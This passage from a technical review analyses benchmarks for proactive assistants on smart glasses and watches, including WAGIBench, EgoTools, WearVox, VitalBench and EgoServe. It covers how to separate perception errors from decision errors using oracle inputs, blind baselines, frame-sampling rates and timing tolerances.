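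At least one example fits the second explanation. A wearer in a cluttered space likes to listen to music while tidying, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B suggested tips for organising a home even with the clean history. This may not be a selection error either, because the caption of the earlier episode describes someone inspecting a garage full of cars and scattered items but doesn't mention tidying. The clean history leaves out irrelevant episodes, but it can still contain the captioning models' mistakes and omissions.

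A real assistant has to filter its own inputs. *ProAgent* reports that the agent's accuracy fell as the prompt included more facts about the wearer that were irrelevant to the current scene. The system therefore detects objects in the picture, infers from them whether the wearer is, for example, shopping or cooking, and loads only the preferences for that situation. On the 300-item Lite set of Yang and colleagues, this gave up to 13.9% higher accuracy than loading every preference or a random selection of the same size. The random selection controls for the effect of a shorter prompt. But the filter relies on perception, so if the detector mistakes a shop for a kitchen, the agent loses the preferences it needs.

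### Reanalysing the predictions in pairs

Individual predictions could show which recordings a change of input affected, which averages for small, medium and large models don't. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, these predictions are public for seven input settings and available for non-commercial use. The lab's page covers 2,921 of the 3,477 recordings and eight models, including Llama-4-Scout but not GPT-4.1. It contains the written goals and a score for each from a language-model grader. The page doesn't name the seven settings, but they are presumably the ones Veerabadran and colleagues compared: video alone, video with each of the other three inputs, video with the clean version of the app data or the history, and everything together.

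For recordings with a cue in the app data, an analyst could compare the same model's answers under three of these settings. The table shows example answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Video only | With app data | With clean app data | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model needed the cue and found it | It misnames a film until the app data mention *Inside Out 2* |
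| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The cue was lost among other entries | It suggests board-game videos only when the calendar contains nothing but a game night |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model ignored the cue or needed something else | It suggests Christmas decorations despite a deadline for a university application |
| Right | Right | Right | The video was enough, or the model guessed well | |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. In the university example, the clean calendar contains the deadline, but a Christmas tree is visible in the background and the model keeps suggesting decorations. This looks like a decision error, but Veerabadran and colleagues note that most of the relevant information was in the sound, which the model didn't get in any of the three settings. The synthetic phone data may also have confused the model by giving the date as 16 June.

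Some recordings will fit a row by chance, so the analyst should also count the ones that the model gets right with all the app data but wrong with the clean version.

The recordings also aren't independent, because many share a script. The 856 that Veerabadran and colleagues count as having a cue in the app data come from only 44 scripts, about 20 per script. If results within a script have a correlation of 0.3, the 856 recordings contain about as much information as 128 independent ones. The analyst should therefore resample whole scripts.

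An analyst should work from the individual predictions, because the page is easy to misread. It lists the scripted cues as text, including one in which the wearer says she can't find her keys, and gives a success rate of 0% for that item. But the sample answers mention knives and hiking equipment, so these models were clearly responding to the pictures and not to the cue. The overall success rates also seem to combine several settings, since one item has a rate of 39%, which eight scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 can't produce. In the fish-oil example, Llama-4-Scout got full marks for suggesting that the wearer check a lottery ticket. Either the grader was very lenient or the page shows an answer from one setting with a score from another.

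### Quiet moments and off-script footage

Staying silent is never the correct response in WAGIBench, and Veerabadran and colleagues say that testing when to act would require a new dataset with more negative examples. This also limits what the ablations can show. Clean app data make it easier to choose the right help but might also make an agent speak too often, and WAGIBench would measure only the benefit.

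Veerabadran and colleagues also removed most of their footage. Of the 264 hours they collected, 155 passed an initial quality review, and 29 remained after they cut everything that wasn't part of the script. This last cut shortened the average clip from about 160 seconds to 30. The models get 32 frames per clip, so they see about one frame per second, all from the relevant part of the recording. Spread over the uncut version, the same 32 frames would be five seconds apart, and most would show nothing relevant.

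The video in WAGIBench is always clean. We know how much irrelevant phone data and history affect the models, but not how much irrelevant video does, although a wearable camera produces far more of it. Running the models on the uncut recordings would measure this effect. The extra 126 hours might also supply moments when the wearer wants no help, but someone would first have to check this, because the raters marked only which footage belonged to the script.

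### Blind baselines and shuffled frames

None of the seven settings leaves out the video, so we also don't know how well a model would do on WAGIBench without it. It could beat chance by guessing a search, since about two thirds of the goals are searches. The options in the harder multiple-choice questions may also reveal the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues chose wrong options that resemble the right one but not each other, so the right answer may often be the one most similar to the rest. In their example, the right answer is to search for how to train a dog to sit, and the other options are about how to care for a tree, how to memorise information, and dog videos. A blind baseline would show how much such patterns help a model.

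*EgoTools* includes a blind baseline for its eight-option questions about tool use. Qwen3-VL-8B answered them with four versions of the visual input. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Input | All questions | Perception | Procedure | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 frames in order | 51.7 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| The same frames, shuffled | 49.3 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| The middle frame only | 46.9 | 45.9 | 51.0 | 45.7 |
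| Text only | 42.7 | 36.1 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The model scored 51.7% with the video and 42.7% from the questions and options alone. Chance would give 12.5%, so the model kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance without any video. Suppose it always answers correctly when it finds the decisive evidence in the video, and otherwise does as well as it does without the video. It would then have found that evidence for only about 16% of the questions, because (51.7 − 42.7) / (100 − 42.7) = 0.16.

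*EgoTools* emphasises the nine points that video adds and takes them as confirmation that the benchmark can't be solved from language alone. That is a reasonable conclusion about the benchmark, especially as people who watched the videos scored 83.2%. But the model's score without video is more worrying for someone diagnosing the model. Most of its correct answers may not depend on the clips, so its 51.7% score with video doesn't show that it understands about half of them.

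The blind score was this high even though the researchers had tried to remove shortcuts. In an earlier version, the correct answer was on average 2.2 standard deviations longer than the wrong ones, so a model could do well by picking the longest option. They corrected this and replaced wrong options in questions that models could answer from the text. Much of the remaining blind score may come from common sense, such as knowing that a spatula is good for lifting an egg. Running the model on the options without the question would show how much still comes from the way the options are written.

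A proactive agent needs common sense about the wearer, so a high blind score isn't necessarily a flaw. On continuous video, a blind baseline also needs a rule for when to speak. One simple baseline makes the wearer's most common request at fixed intervals.

Shuffling the frames tests whether an agent uses their order. A bus arriving and a bus leaving can produce the same frames in opposite orders, but only a bus leaving is a reason to offer the next departure. If shuffling doesn't change an agent's score, the agent may not be using the order, or the test may not require it. A better test would use pairs of clips in which reversing the frames changes the right answer.

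In *EgoTools*, shuffling lowered the model's score by 2.4 points, or about 24 questions in 1,000. How easily chance could produce this drop depends on how many answers changed. If 100 changed, with 62 becoming wrong and 38 becoming right, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about once in 60 tries. If 300 changed, with 162 becoming wrong and 138 becoming right, it would do so about once in six.

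The procedure questions appear to depend most on order, with a loss of 3.2 points, but this is only seven or eight questions. The perception questions lost 2.6 points, or five or six questions. (The exact numbers are uncertain because some of the percentages don't fit the stated number of questions. No whole number out of 222, for example, gives 57.1%. The results fit a set of about 900 questions better than the stated 1,000.)

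### Lower video sampling rates

Reducing the video's quality in steps, instead of removing it altogether, can show how much quality the agent needs. This matters on glasses because every frame uses power. *ProAgent* tested this on annotated real recordings by lowering the rate at which the system sampled frames, measuring its recall, and comparing its captions with those produced from one frame per second. Both recall and caption quality fell markedly as frames became rarer. Low rates made little difference when the wearer stayed still, but the agent missed important events when the wearer was moving. The final system therefore samples every 5 seconds when the wearer is moving or near a place such as a shop or station, and every 60 seconds otherwise.

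A simple model shows how to read such a curve. If a cue is visible for 10 seconds, an agent that samples a frame at least every 10 seconds is certain to capture it. With a frame every 20 seconds the chance is one half, and with a frame every minute it is one sixth. Suppose the agent decides correctly in 80% of cases when it has a frame of the cue and guesses correctly in 30% when it doesn't. Its score is 80% with a frame at least every 10 seconds, 55% with a frame every 20 seconds and 38% with a frame every minute.

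As the frame rate drops, the curve stays flat while the agent still gets every cue, then falls towards the score it would reach by guessing. More frames won't help in the flat part, so the remaining errors there must come from misreading the frames the agent already has or from bad decisions. If the curve is still rising at the highest rate, the agent probably needs more frames. In practice the bend is less sharp, because cues last for different lengths of time and some frames are too blurred to use.

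Removing frames can also lower recall by giving an assistant fewer chances to speak, whatever it perceives. In normal use, *ProAgent* decides whether to help each time it receives a frame. The period in which wearers would accept help lasts 2.8 minutes on average. Fewer frames would lower recall even for an agent that ignored the video. If such an agent spoke at random on 1% of its chances, it would speak at least once during 82% of periods of that length with a frame every second, 16% with a frame every 10 seconds, and 3% with a frame every minute.

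If the sampling test worked in the same way, some of the measured fall in recall may come from agents having fewer chances to speak. Recall hardly fell for wearers who stayed still, even though their agents also had fewer chances, which is evidence that this doesn't explain the whole fall. But help may be welcome for longer when someone sits at a desk than when she walks past a shop, so having fewer chances could still explain all of it. Reporting false detections at each sampling rate would help, because an agent that speaks at random also makes fewer of them when it has fewer chances to speak.

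The fall in caption quality doesn't prove that worse captions caused the missed help either, because lower sampling rates could reduce caption quality and recall separately. The finished version of *ProAgent* works directly from the images, so a separately generated caption need not affect its decisions. The caption measures, BLEU and ROUGE, also count only the words and phrases two texts share. A caption that says "coach" instead of "bus" loses points although it is just as useful, while one that omits the departing bus but repeats everything else can score well. Because the reference caption is also machine-generated, a mistake that appears at every sampling rate doesn't lower the score.

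To test whether worse captions cause missed help, an experimenter could run a caption-based agent twice, letting it decide once per second both times. The first run would use captions based on a frame every second, and the second would use captions based on a frame every 20 seconds, with everything else unchanged. If recall fell in the second run without a matching fall in false detections, the lost information would be responsible. The experimenter could then check whether the captions for the newly missed events still mention the cue, to find how many of those misses are perception errors.

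## Sound, motion and body readings

A proactive agent rarely works from raw sound, motion or pulse signals. Other programs first turn these signals into words, activity names and numbers, and any mistakes they make come before the agent starts to reason. These mistakes are hard to notice afterwards because, while blur is visible in a camera frame, a reading of "150 beats per minute" looks the same whether the sensor measured it well or badly.

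These signals also make it easier to separate perception errors from decision errors. An experimenter can replace a transcript with the correct words, or a heart rate with a better measurement, without choosing which details of a scene to describe. The agent still gets the same kind of input, so a change in its score comes mostly from the correction.

### Speech: the words, the speaker and the addressee

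A speech recogniser can drop, replace or invent words. In one WAGIBench recording from Veerabadran and colleagues, the wearer says he is looking for his keys but the transcript is empty, so the model's irrelevant suggestion looks like a failure to infer his intent.

Even when the agent has the right words, it has to identify who said them and to whom. "Look up my vet appointment" is a request to the agent if the wearer says it to the glasses, but not if a bystander says it to a phone. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* points out that other people's speech also interferes with recognising the wearer's words, and that the resulting errors may accumulate in later steps.

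WearVox tests all of this with 3,842 recordings from multi-microphone glasses. Lin and colleagues had groups of two or three people loosely act out scripts, with conversation partners in front of the wearer and bystanders at various angles. The recordings consist of 547 questions that come with search results, 588 general-knowledge questions, 1,125 requests that need a tool, 582 cases of speech not meant for the device, and 1,000 conversations to translate.

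For speech not meant for the device, the model should output a signal that keeps the assistant silent. Lin and colleagues mix these 582 recordings with 500 of the tool requests and give the model the same instructions for both. A model would score 54% if it always stayed silent and 46% if it never did. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Questions with search results | General knowledge | Tool calls | Silence or response | Translation |
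|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 29.4 | 20.4 | 5.7 | 59.9 | 14.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 10.1 | 31.5 | 63.0 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 35.8 | 29.8 | 7.3 | 60.4 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 50.5 | 59.4 | 8.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 with Whisper | 57.8 | 70.6 | 35.7 | 73.8 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.0 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 88.2 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 48.8 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 91.4 | 70.1 |
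| Llama 4 Scout, one channel | 43.3 | 42.5 | 58.5 | 85.4 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout, two channels | 43.3 | 42.2 | 63.9 | 93.9 | – |

These models are now old, but their scores show that a speech benchmark can combine several kinds of failure. GPT-4o Audio failed on nine out of ten tool requests. Poor speech recognition can't be the main reason, because the model answered 59% of the general-knowledge questions. Lin and colleagues report that it occasionally answered in words instead of calling a tool, and suspect that it was trained too little on structured text output.

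GPT-5 with Whisper answered the most questions correctly but was well behind Gemini at staying silent when it should. Whisper's transcript doesn't identify the speaker or preserve tone of voice, so GPT-5 may have lacked the information needed to tell whether a remark was meant for it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 24 points on tool calls when it reasoned before answering on the same recordings. Many of its original failures were therefore probably not caused by mishearing. However, the reasoning may also have helped it reconstruct words it had only partly made out, so the gain doesn't measure decision errors alone.

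### Noisy recordings and additional channels

Most models scored lower outdoors and in noise. The next table gives percent accuracy, averaged over all tasks except translation, for four of the twelve background types Lin and colleagues list.

| Background | Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini, thinking | GPT-5 with Whisper | Llama, one channel | Llama, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
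| Quiet office | 624 | 68.1 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Conversation 1 m away | 630 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| Construction 15 m away | 358 | 47.2 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 70.1 |
| Wind | 42 | 28.6 | 40.5 | 57.1 | 23.8 | 33.3 |

The 21 points that Gemini lost between the quiet office and the construction site may not be due only to perception error, because these are different recordings, possibly with a different mix of tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that people recorded the questions mainly in quiet rooms, which would explain why additional channels didn't help with questions. If so, the noisy recordings contain relatively more tool requests, which were Gemini's weakest task.

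Lin and colleagues attribute Kimi-Audio's better performance outdoors than indoors to noisy recordings in its training data, but this explanation has the same problem. Kimi-Audio handled 63% of the tool requests and far fewer of the questions, so a larger share of tool requests outdoors would also raise its score there. Lin and colleagues also conclude that wind hurts every system, although GPT-5 with Whisper scored 57% in wind and 58% overall. Its score in wind is based on only 42 recordings and has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

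The two Llama models allow a fairer comparison, because they received the same recordings and share a language model and speech encoder. Both get the merged, beamformed channel, and one also gets the channel of a single microphone, usually the clearest one. In the quiet office the second channel made no difference, but near construction work it raised accuracy by 11 points, or about 40 recordings. This is what we would expect if better perception caused the gain, although Lin and colleagues trained the two models separately, so they may differ in other ways.

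The second channel seems to help more with identifying speakers than with recognising words. On simulated recordings of read speech, it reduced the share of wrong words from 8.6% to 7.4%. On WearVox's test of when to stay silent, it reduced errors from 14.6% to 6.1%. (The two tests use different recordings, so the comparison is rough.)

The direction of a voice can show who is speaking, but not whom they are addressing. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a companion says that they are late and the wearer calls back that she is coming. Her voice comes from the same place as when she makes a request. An agent that responds may have made a perception error by mistaking the companion's words for hers, or a decision error by treating the remark as a request even though it understood who said what. Giving the agent a correct transcript with the speakers' names would separate the two cases,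 because only an agent that made the perception error should then stop responding.

Lin and colleagues don't report a run with correct transcripts. Their closest test is the translation task, where they gave GPT-5 with Whisper the correct boundaries and speaker for each turn, so its score of 92.9% comes from a partial oracle run. Correct speaker labels raise the score a lot because the grader gives no credit for a translation under the wrong speaker's name. The 17-point lead over GPT-4o Audio is therefore weak evidence of which system translates better.

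A full oracle run would be easy. *JOVE ICE* (2026), a system that divides work between glasses, phone and cloud, used 4,260 WearVox items with reference transcripts for a text-only evaluation. (The number probably exceeds 3,842 because 500 requests appear in two tasks.) Comparing one language model's scores on these transcripts and on Whisper's output would give an oracle gap for the words. The gap would probably be small for questions with search results, because the results may contain a name that Whisper transcribed incorrectly.

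### Activities recognised from the wrist

Motion sensors in a watch measure how the wrist accelerates and rotates. An activity recogniser divides this signal into short windows and labels each one with the most likely activity from a fixed list. It can confuse activities that move the wrist in similar ways, and it may label an activity that isn't on the list as one that is.

*Proactive Conversational Assistant for Procedural Manual Tasks based on Audio and IMU* (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses no video to guide a person through assembling a table or making soup. A watch on the dominant wrist records sound and, with an IMU (a set of motion sensors), movement. About once per second, a neural network recognises activities such as sanding, drilling or chopping. A rule-based program, the orchestrator, counts these activities, works out the current step and can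 suggest a message. A small language model then decides what to say, if anything.

The recogniser sometimes mistakes screwing for sanding or drilling, and stir-frying for chopping. Mahfuz and colleagues report low recall for screwing and stir-frying and acknowledge that such errors make the assistant worse at following and guiding the user.

A single recognition error can have lasting effects because the orchestrator keeps a running count. Suppose the user has put in five of the six screws that hold the long frames, and the recogniser labels the sixth as drilling. The orchestrator's count stays at five, and it registers that the user has started drilling too early. The assistant then wrongly corrects the user, and the count stays wrong. The table needs ten such screws before drilling. If the recogniser has a 95% chance of detecting each one, it counts all ten correctly 60% of the time.

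The recogniser's validation scores may also be better than its performance in a real kitchen or workshop. The data for turning the heat on and off are recordings of people screwing and unscrewing. The lifting data have no sound, so the network received zeros in place of audio and could have learned that a completely silent input means lifting, although real lifting makes some noise. Unscrewing had only ten validation samples, so each one changes recall by ten percentage points.

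Mahfuz and colleagues tested the guidance on a different kind of data, 1,000 conversations per task written by a program. Lines from the user and the assistant alternate with activity labels from the watch. The user sometimes makes mistakes, but the labels always match what the user did. After the language models trained on 900 of the conversations, the recall of their answers to questions rose by 150%, precision by 50% and the rating from a GPT-5 grader by 55%, averaged over both tasks and three model sizes. These are relative gains, so a rise of 150% could mean going from 20% to 50%.

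The criterion for recall and precision is lenient. A message counts as correct if its similarity to the reference exceeds 0.3 or if a second model finds at least weak evidence that it implies the reference, so an instruction that names the short frame instead of the long one might well pass. The prompt also lists the key instructions and possible mistakes, so even untrained models delivered those fairly well.

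The guidance scores therefore appear to come from a test with correct activity labels, and Mahfuz and colleagues do not report results with the recogniser's own labels. The test shows roughly how well the assistant guides someone when it has the right labels, an oracle score that most tests of proactive agents lack. It does not show how much worse the guidance gets when the recogniser supplies the labels. With correct labels, the unneeded remarks that lower the assistant's precision can't be perception errors. GPT-5, which they also tried as the assistant, kept encouraging the user after every drilling step.

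The missing run wouldn't require new recordings. An experimenter could take the 100 validation conversations for each task, change or delete activity labels as often as the recogniser gets them wrong, and rerun both the orchestrator and the language model. The drop in the guidance score would estimate the effect of recognition errors, but not of errors that the labels can't express. If the user chops radishes instead of carrots, for example, the label "chop" is correct but doesn't reveal the mistake.

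### Heart rate from light and from electrodes

A watch usually estimates heart rate by photoplethysmography, or PPG. It shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes slightly as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels. Movement shifts the sensor and the blood beneath it, which can change the returning light more than the pulse does. Steady movement is particularly troublesome because it produces its own rhythm. If someone takes 150 steps per minute, the watch may report the steps as a heart rate of 150.

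An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the skin. Movement usually affects it less than PPG, which makes it a suitable reference. An experimenter can run the agent once with the heart rate from PPG and once with the heart rate from the ECG, keeping everything else the same. The difference in scores is the oracle gap for heart rate.

VitalBench, the benchmark that accompanies *VitalAgent*, contains the data needed to tell perception errors from decision errors. One of its four sources, PPG-DaLiA, combines wrist PPG with activity labels and a heart rate from an ECG. The ECG heart rate is the correct answer to questions about pulse rate. The benchmark hides it from the agent, so VitalAgent has to use its tools to compute the heart rate from the raw signal.

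VitalAgent's oracle test covered only the systems it was compared with. In the ordinary condition, these systems received values estimated from the signals. In the oracle condition, they received correct numerical values, such as heart rate. It isn't clear whether they also received the ECG reference, because the appendix describes the supplied values as numerical fields of the stored records but lists the ECG reference separately, among the hidden fields.

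When correct values replaced estimated ones, accuracy on questions about the current moment rose from 54.5% to 81.9% for the best of these systems. Of the 123 questions that asked directly for a value, four of the five comparison set-ups got 79 or 80 right with estimated values and all 123 with correct ones. For these four, the gap is entirely perception error, but the test is trivial because the system only has to repeat a number it has been given. The fifth, PHIA, got only 63 right even with correct values, so better measurement alone would not fix it.

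VitalAgent answered 122 of the 123 from the raw signals, so an oracle run could hardly improve that result. An oracle run would be more useful for questions about longer periods, where VitalAgent scored 55.7%. In 53 cases it gave the wrong highest heart rate, which its designers attribute to difficulty with numerical reasoning over time. But a maximum is especially sensitive to sensor errors, because a single false reading of 150 can replace a true maximum of 120. Rerunning these questions with ECG values, where they exist, would show how many failures come from reasoning. The designers' error categories can't show this, because they count a failure as a wrong final answer whenever the tools ran successfully, even if a tool returned a wrong number.

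Their robustness test has the same limit. They replaced up to half of the critical tool results with explicit failure messages, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, or to 65% without the step that checks results. But a loose sensor usually returns a plausible number rather than a failure message, and the designers note that they did not test noisy signals.

### Detected episodes without an alert

VitalBench also tests alerts, using 90 hours of ECG recordings from 69 people. The recordings contain 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that the agent should warn about. *VitalAgent*, with a pretrained ECG model as its detector, issued a new alert in only 12 of them, a missed-alert rate of 74%. Poor detection is an unlikely cause, because the detector recognised 99.8% of the ten-second windows with fibrillation and found at least one in every episode.

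In most of the other 35 episodes, the agent gave no alert because of the rules it applies after detection. It warns only if the detector finds strong enough evidence in three consecutive windows, and 14 episodes didn't meet this condition. Eleven of those were shorter than 30 seconds, which is too short to meet it. The remaining 21 episodes met the condition, but the agent suppressed the new alert because an earlier one was still open.

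This suppression may be reasonable, since a wearer who was just warned doesn't need another warning every few minutes. Perception errors may also cause it. The detector wrongly reported fibrillation in 13% of the normal windows, and several such errors in a row could keep an old alert open until the next real episode. Counting the normal windows between the earlier alert and each of the 21 episodes would show how often this happened.

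A simpler detector based on the intervals between heartbeats recognised only 79% of the fibrillation windows but led to alerts in 24 episodes, twice as many as the ECG model. It also produced 4.1 unmatched alerts per hour, compared with 0.2 for the ECG model. Ranking the detectors only by the share of episodes with an alert would therefore put the worse one first.

Two runs used the same combination of the two detectors, but one added a language model that could raise an alert's urgency without changing what the detectors had found. Adding the model increased the number of episodes with an alert from 12 to 15 and the unmatched alerts from 3.4 to 3.9 per hour. Since detection was identical, both increases come from the decision to alert. The designers see no clear net benefit.

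### A reading of 150 beats per minute

The alert test doesn't include errors from PPG because it uses only ECG. Suppose the woman who missed her bus takes the underground instead and hurries up a long flight of stairs. Her watch shows 150 beats per minute, and the agent asks whether she is in distress. She is fine, so this is a false detection.

The sensor may have reported 150 beats per minute because it picked up her steps, while her heart was beating at 105. Or her heart rate may really have been 150 because of the stairs, and the agent mistook it for a sign of distress. The ECG distinguishes these two cases, but it can't show why a heart rate is high. To explain a high heart rate, the experimenter also needs a reliable record of what she was doing, such as video or a change in altitude, and her own account of how she felt.

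| ECG heart rate | Activity | How she felt | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | Stairs | Fine | Sensor error |
| 150 | Stairs | Fine | Correct reading, cause misread |
| 150 | Sitting | Distressed | Correct offer of help |
| 105 | Sitting | Distressed | Correct offer based on a wrong reading |

The second row doesn't show why the agent misread the cause. If its input recorded that she was climbing stairs, it made a decision error. If its activity recogniser had labelled the climb as standing, the agent received a correct heart rate but the wrong activity, which is a perception error in the motion data. The activity record also has to cover the previous few minutes, because heart rate stays high after exercise. If the record shows only that she is now standing on the platform, the agent has some reason to treat her high heart rate as a problem.

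As with captioning and reasoning models, the order of the corrections matters. In a hypothetical set of 100 false alarms at heart-rate readings near 150, 80 occur during exercise. The ECG shows a much lower heart rate in 40 of those 80 and confirms the reading in the other 40 and in the 20 outside exercise. If the agent gets the ECG values first, 60 false alarms remain. If it gets correct activity labels first, a sensible agent ignores all 80 alarms during exercise, including the 40 caused by sensor errors, and adding the ECG values removes none of the remaining 20.

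So the sensor seems responsible for either 40 false alarms or none. Sensor errors should therefore be counted by comparing the PPG readings directly with the ECG, and not only by looking at changes in the agent's behaviour. Errors that are harmless in this test can matter elsewhere. A sensor that follows slow steps instead of the pulse could report 100 when the heart rate is 170, and the agent would stay silent.

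PPG-DaLiA would allow a first test of this kind. If none of its participants needed help during the recordings, every alert would be a false detection. An experimenter could then compare how many alerts the assistant gives when it receives PPG values and when it receives ECG values, each with and without the activity labels. The test would not measure missed detections.

### Body readings together with egocentric video

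No published benchmark seems to test proactive help based on both egocentric video and body readings such as heart rate. The video benchmarks by Liao et al. and Gong et al. and the field recordings for *ProAgent* have no pulse data, and VitalBench has no video. *Pro²Assist* (2026) uses several kinds of sensor data from smart glasses, but it tracks the steps of a task rather than the wearer's condition.

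*egoEMOTION* (2025) provides a PPG signal with an ECG to check it, video of what the wearer was doing and the wearer's own report of their emotions, which are the references that the stairs example requires. Participants wore camera glasses that also tracked their eyes and head movements, with a PPG sensor in the nose pad. Other sensors recorded pulse and skin conductance at the ear and fingers, and chest belts recorded the ECG and breathing. The dataset is for recognising emotions and personality, so it would need additional labels for when help is welcome.

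## Late recognition and late decisions in continuous video

An agent that works from continuous video can recognise the cue and choose the right help but still fail by offering it too late. Suppose the agent tells the woman at the bus stop about the next departure ten seconds after her bus pulls away. It may have taken eight seconds to recognise that the bus was leaving. It may have recognised this immediately but waited in case the driver stopped for her. Or it may have decided almost at once and then taken nine seconds to produce the message.

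### One timeline for three slow agents

Recognition and decision happen inside a model, so we need to define when each occurs. The recognition time is that of the first frame after which the agent would report, if asked, that the bus is leaving. The decision time is that of the first frame after which it chooses to speak. The message comes later because the model has to process that frame and write the text.

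| Agent | Bus pulls away | Recognition | Decision | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to recognise | 0 s | 8 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| Cautious | 0 s | 1 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| Slow to compute | 0 s | 1 s | 1 s | 10 s |

All three count as correct if the benchmark accepts offers up to 15 seconds after the cue, but as wrong if the limit is 5 seconds.

Pausing the video while the model computes separates the third agent, which is slow to compute, from the other two. Each offer then gets the timestamp of the last frame the model received, which excludes computing time. All three agents are ten seconds late on a real device, but with the video paused, the third is one second late and the others are eight seconds late. The difference between an agent's two delays is its computing time. Neither delay distinguishes slow recognition from caution.

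Caution can also be sensible. *Pro²Assist*, the assistant for step-by-step tasks, compares each prediction with its earlier ones so a single misread moment doesn't trigger a message. A check like this can block wrong messages, but it can also delay correct ones.

A late offer of help usually counts as both a missed detection and a false one. Suppose help is due 100 times and an agent makes 60 appropriate offers, 30 within 5 seconds of the cue and 30 between 5 and 15 seconds after it. With a 5-second window, the agent's precision is 50%, recall is 30% and F1 is 0.375. With a 15-second window, F1 doubles to 0.75.

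Unlike a single score, F1 scores measured with several timing windows can show whether an agent's offers were late, though not why. If F1 rises steeply as the window widens, many of the offers were late. If it hardly rises, the agent was mostly responding to things that didn't call for help, or not responding at all.

### Wide windows and early offers

Gong and colleagues built EgoServe from three collections of egocentric video: five days of three people's lives from EgoLife, 191 HoloAssist videos in which an instructor guides someone through a task, and 87 cooking videos from CaptainCook4D. The benchmark has about 3,400 occasions for help, which fall into ten types. Safety alerts need only the current scene, while advice on habits may need several days of history.

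The tolerance around the annotated period is 60 seconds for EgoLife, 25 for CaptainCook4D and 10 for HoloAssist. All three slow agents would therefore pass on EgoLife. So would an agent that brought up the timetable 50 seconds before the bus left, because the tolerance applies both before and after the period.

Wide windows also let some randomly timed offers count as correct. If one type of help is due three times an hour, windows of at least two minutes each cover at least a tenth of the hour, so offers of that type made at random moments would have a precision of at least about 10%. For comparison, the best agent on EgoServe has an average F1 of only 8.0%.

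That agent, EgoMemo, combines GPT-5-mini with a memory of earlier scenes. GPT-5-mini without this memory reaches 4.7%. Gong and colleagues blame timing more than response quality for the low scores of the models without memory, but offers of the wrong type and unneeded offers also fail to match. Repeating the evaluation with several time tolerances would show how much of the failure is due to timing.

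In HoloAssist, the reference moments may be late. Some occasions come from the instructor's corrections, and an instructor takes time to notice a mistake, decide to step in and start talking, just as the agent does in the timeline. If the annotated period starts with the correction, it starts after these delays, and an agent that speaks as soon as the mistake is visible would appear early.

Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, use gradual penalties instead of a fixed window. Their benchmark, P³IBench, gives the model an instruction at the start, such as to report when somebody washes the plates, and then plays the video. A reply at time t to an event due at time τ gets the score

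score = c · exp(−0.05 · |t − τ|)

where c is between 0 and 1 and measures whether the content is right. A perfect reply keeps 61% of its score after ten seconds and half after 14. If the model replies more than once to the same event, the best score is divided by the number of replies. A perfect, punctual reply with one repetition therefore gets 0.5, the same as a single perfect reply 14 seconds late.

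Cui and colleagues report two versions of the score. PRS-U assigns each reply to the latest event that is already due and gives no credit for replies before the first event. PRS-B assigns each reply to the nearest event, so early replies can earn points. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,300 new examples and some existing data, its average PRS-B rose from 28.6 to 42.1, which they present as a clear improvement, but its average PRS-U over the same five tasks fell from 24.6 to 22.3.

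Most of the reported improvement comes from accident warnings in dashcam videos, where PRS-B rose from 41.8 to 87.6 but PRS-U only from 30.9 to 32.9. The trained model evidently warns earlier, which may be right for accidents, since a warning after the collision is useless. But MMDuet2 scored 0 on this task after staying silent throughout the periods when a warning was due, so every clip apparently requires a warning. A model that had learned to warn early in every driving clip would therefore also do well. Adding uneventful drives would help distinguish such a model from one that recognises danger.

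Early replies can also be mistaken for silence. JoyAI-VL-Interaction gave no warning during the annotated period of 79 of the 100 accidents, and Cui and colleagues count it among the models that are too silent. (Their text swaps its figure with MMDuet2's, but their chart and scores fit the figure given here.) However, its PRS-B on accidents is 50.6, while its PRS-U is 19.7. The extra 31 points come from warnings before the event was due, so in many of those 79 cases the model had already given a warning.

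### Frame intervals and computing time

In ProactEgoMem, the share of punctual actions depends heavily on the tolerance. The next table shows the approximate percentages that Liao and colleagues report for most models, alongside those for an ideal agent that always acts on the first frame after the event. The models' percentages cover only matched actions, and the ideal agent's again assume one frame per second and evenly spread events.

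| Tolerance | Ideal agent | Notifications | Starting a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 20 | 10–30 | 5–20 |
| 0.5 s | 50 | 20–40 | 10–30 |
| 1.0 s | 100 | 50–80 | 30–60 |

At 0.2 seconds, the ideal agent would do no better than many of the models, so this strict measure mostly reflects the interval between frames. At one second, the models clearly do worse than the ideal agent.

Liao and colleagues take the late starts as a sign that the models are reactive by nature, but the frame rate alone could explain the delay for notifications. The median notification delay is only about 0.4 seconds, and waiting for the next frame would produce a median delay of 0.5 seconds.

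Some models also appear punctual because they send notifications so often that one is always close to the right moment. VideoLLaMA3-7B has the best result at 0.2 seconds, 28.8% when it reports where objects are. It matched about 99 of the 481 events with a precision of 0.5%, which implies roughly 20,000 notifications in about 19,200 seconds of video, or about one per second.

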